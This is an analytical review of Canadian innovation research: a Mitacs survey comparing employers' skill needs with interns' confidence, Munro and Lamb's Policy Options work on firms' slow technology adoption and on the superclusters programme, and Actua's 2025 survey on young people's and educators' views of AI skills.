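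Mitacs's full report sorts skills into ten categories, from engineering and science to management, design and policy analysis. The most important distinction in its argument is between general and specialised skills. Everyone on an innovation team needs general skills such as critical thinking, communication, teamwork and basic data skills, while only some members need specialised skills such as programming, advanced statistics and financial management.

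Employers most often named science, technology, engineering and mathematics as critical to their projects (60%), followed by critical thinking and creativity (49%). Needs shifted somewhat as projects went on. Of organisations still identifying a problem, 60% needed critical thinking and creativity and 37% needed engineering, while 50% of those designing a solution needed each. The figures for organisations putting a solution into practice are much less reliable, because only 8% of respondents, or about 13 organisations, had reached that stage. Munro and Lamb advised caution with that group and described the differences between stages as matters of emphasis.

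The results for management were clearer. The share of employers who wanted team management skills somewhere on the team was 41 percentage points higher than the share who wanted them from the intern. For project management, the difference was 32 points. In 2017, Munro had named weak management as one of the four causes of Canada's lag, and many people have responded to that problem by calling for more management training. Munro and Lamb qualified this advice, arguing that not every future innovator needs to be a manager and that a course may not be enough for those who do, since employers seem to give these jobs to people with experience.

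The report also compares employers' needs with interns' confidence:

| Skill | Employers calling it very important for the intern | Interns very confident in it |
|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking and problem-solving | 65% | 43% |
| Literature review | 60% | 44% |
| Solutions design | 48% | 26% |
| Prototyping and testing | 37% | 19% |
| Empathy | 34% | 38% |
| Productivity software | 31% | 54% |

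The 22-point difference in the first row doesn't show how many internships lacked an intern confident in critical thinking. Suppose 65 of 100 internships needed strong critical thinking and 43 of 100 interns were confident in it. If all 43 went where the skill was needed, 22 internships would lack a confident intern. If as many as possible went elsewhere, 57 would. Confidence is also a poor measure of ability, since students may underrate or overrate themselves. Munro and Lamb acknowledged that the two sets of questions did not line up directly and wrote only of gaps worth thinking about.

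The chief executive of Mitacs was less cautious in a Times Colonist commentary, *Training of students needs to be better aligned with skills employers need*. It cites the finding that 54% of interns were confident in productivity software as a sign that they lack skills businesses rely on. In the report, that figure is well above the share of employers who needed the skill from an intern, and Munro and Lamb called it a good sign.

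A bigger limitation is that the survey covered only employers that were already innovating and had already hired a research intern. It can show what Canadian innovators want, but it cannot show whether a lack of skills is why Canada lags in innovation, because it included no firms that do not innovate and no firms in other countries.

Munro and Lamb made 11 recommendations:

- Employers should work out which general and specialised skills their projects need, then plan to hire, train or buy them in for the team as a whole.
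- Students and workers should find out what kinds of innovation their preferred employers pursue, and make a plan to acquire the skills.
- Training organisations should teach general skills to everyone and offer separate paths for specialised ones. They should also use employers' vocabulary, because few employers talk about "social and emotional skills" even when they want people who listen and cooperate.
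- Researchers should study more kinds of employer, especially outside science and technology, and watch people at work as well as surveying them.

The advice is sensible but not always consistent with the findings. One recommendation lists project management among the skills every team member needs, although the survey found that employers mostly wanted it from a few members.

### Why Canadian firms are slow to adopt technology

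Munro's articles in the magazine Policy Options from 2020 to 2022 deal more with what firms and governments do than with skills. In June 2020 he and Dan Breznitz, co-director of the Innovation Policy Lab, argued that the pandemic was a chance to rethink innovation policy and growth. Ten days later Munro and Shiri Breznitz opposed cuts to university and college budgets. In March 2021 Munro and Lamb welcomed a rise in spending on software research.

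The fullest account of adoption is *The pandemic forced Canadian business out of a tech lethargy* (Policy Options, 2022), by Munro and Lamb. They began by observing that Canadians tend to think of innovation as inventing and selling new technology. Munro's broader definition also includes using what others have invented, which Canadian firms had been slow to do. Before the pandemic, they invested less in information and communications technology than firms in many comparable countries.

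The pandemic forced many firms to adopt new tools to keep operating. Munro and Lamb also pointed to a change in how vendors sell technology. For example, a small manufacturer might once have had to pay $200,000 up front for a system that might not suit it. If it can now subscribe for $4,000 a month and cancel after six months, a failed experiment costs $24,000 in fees, plus staff time. Cloud subscriptions are also easier to expand or cut back, and they often come with training and advice, which helps firms with few specialists. Munro and Lamb left open whether firms' attitudes had changed or the old lethargy would return.

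Cheaper technology removes one reason for not adopting it, but has less effect on a firm that faces little competition and sees no need to improve. Munro had raised this problem of motive in 2017, when he asked why Canada "would" innovate.

The federal superclusters programme was meant to build regional concentrations of innovative firms. In *Breaking Canada's Innovation Inertia*, Munro, Ornston and Wolfe (2022) argued that it mostly paid for industry-led research projects, which turned each supercluster into "a mini granting agency". Ottawa had also followed its old practice of spreading the money evenly, with a winning bid in each of five regions. They were more hopeful about the 2022 federal budget, because it revisited the programme's premises and made it more competitive. They thought this would be a step forward if it led to steadier experimentation.

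This criticism is compatible with Munro's view that the gains from innovation should be shared fairly, including between regions, because people in Nova Scotia can get a fair share of the gains without a fixed share of every research programme. But a region that loses a competition for funding also loses some jobs and experience, which the Monitor counts as ways of taking part. A government that followed Munro on both points would need some other way to make up for those losses.

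### Actua and "Ready for AI?"

Actua works through more than 40 universities and colleges to bring science and technology programmes to about 500,000 young people a year. Munro was its Researcher in Residence by March 2020, according to the Monitor's discussion paper, and the Munk School still gave him that title in July 2023. By December 2025, his Bluesky profile listed him as Actua's Director of Research and Innovation.

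Actua's *Ready for AI?* (2025), a survey on AI in education published in June 2025, lists no author. The press release, Actua's *AI Skills Gap* (2025), quotes the charity's chief executive and does not mention Munro. His job makes some involvement plausible, but it is best to attribute the findings to Actua.

The polling firm Abacus Data surveyed 502 educators in November 2024, then 1,000 people aged 12 to 18 and 1,000 parents or caregivers in February 2025. More than nine in ten of the young people had used AI, and 71% said they knew how to use it effectively, but only 38% of educators said the same of their students. The gap was slightly wider for responsible use, at 73% against 36%. Parents fell in between, at 62% for effective use and 64% for responsible use.

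Actua suggested that young people might be overconfident. They may be, but the survey asked for opinions and did not test skills. The two groups also answered different questions, since young people judged themselves and educators judged their students as a group. If 21 students in a class of 30 use AI well, those 21 can truthfully say so, and their teacher can reasonably say that the class as a whole does not. The educators were not necessarily good judges either, since fewer than half thought they had the skills to use AI in the classroom (48%) or to teach students to use it effectively (42%).

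Respondents came from an online panel of people willing to answer surveys, so Actua could not calculate a true margin of error. Actua also had an interest in the result because it was launching its own AI training for students and teachers. It still published the less convenient findings that 28% of educators said other professional training was more pressing and 23% were not interested in training on AI.

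The groups also disagreed about AI's effect on learning. Among young people, 49% thought it improved critical and independent thinking, compared with 31% of educators, while 48% of educators thought it made such thinking worse. Young people were also less worried about inaccurate information, with 57% at least somewhat concerned, compared with 85% of educators. Still, 84% of young people said they had more to learn about AI, and about four in five wanted schools to help teach them to use it responsibly. Outside school, 65% had watched videos or other content online to learn how to use AI, and 27% had been to a camp, club or workshop.
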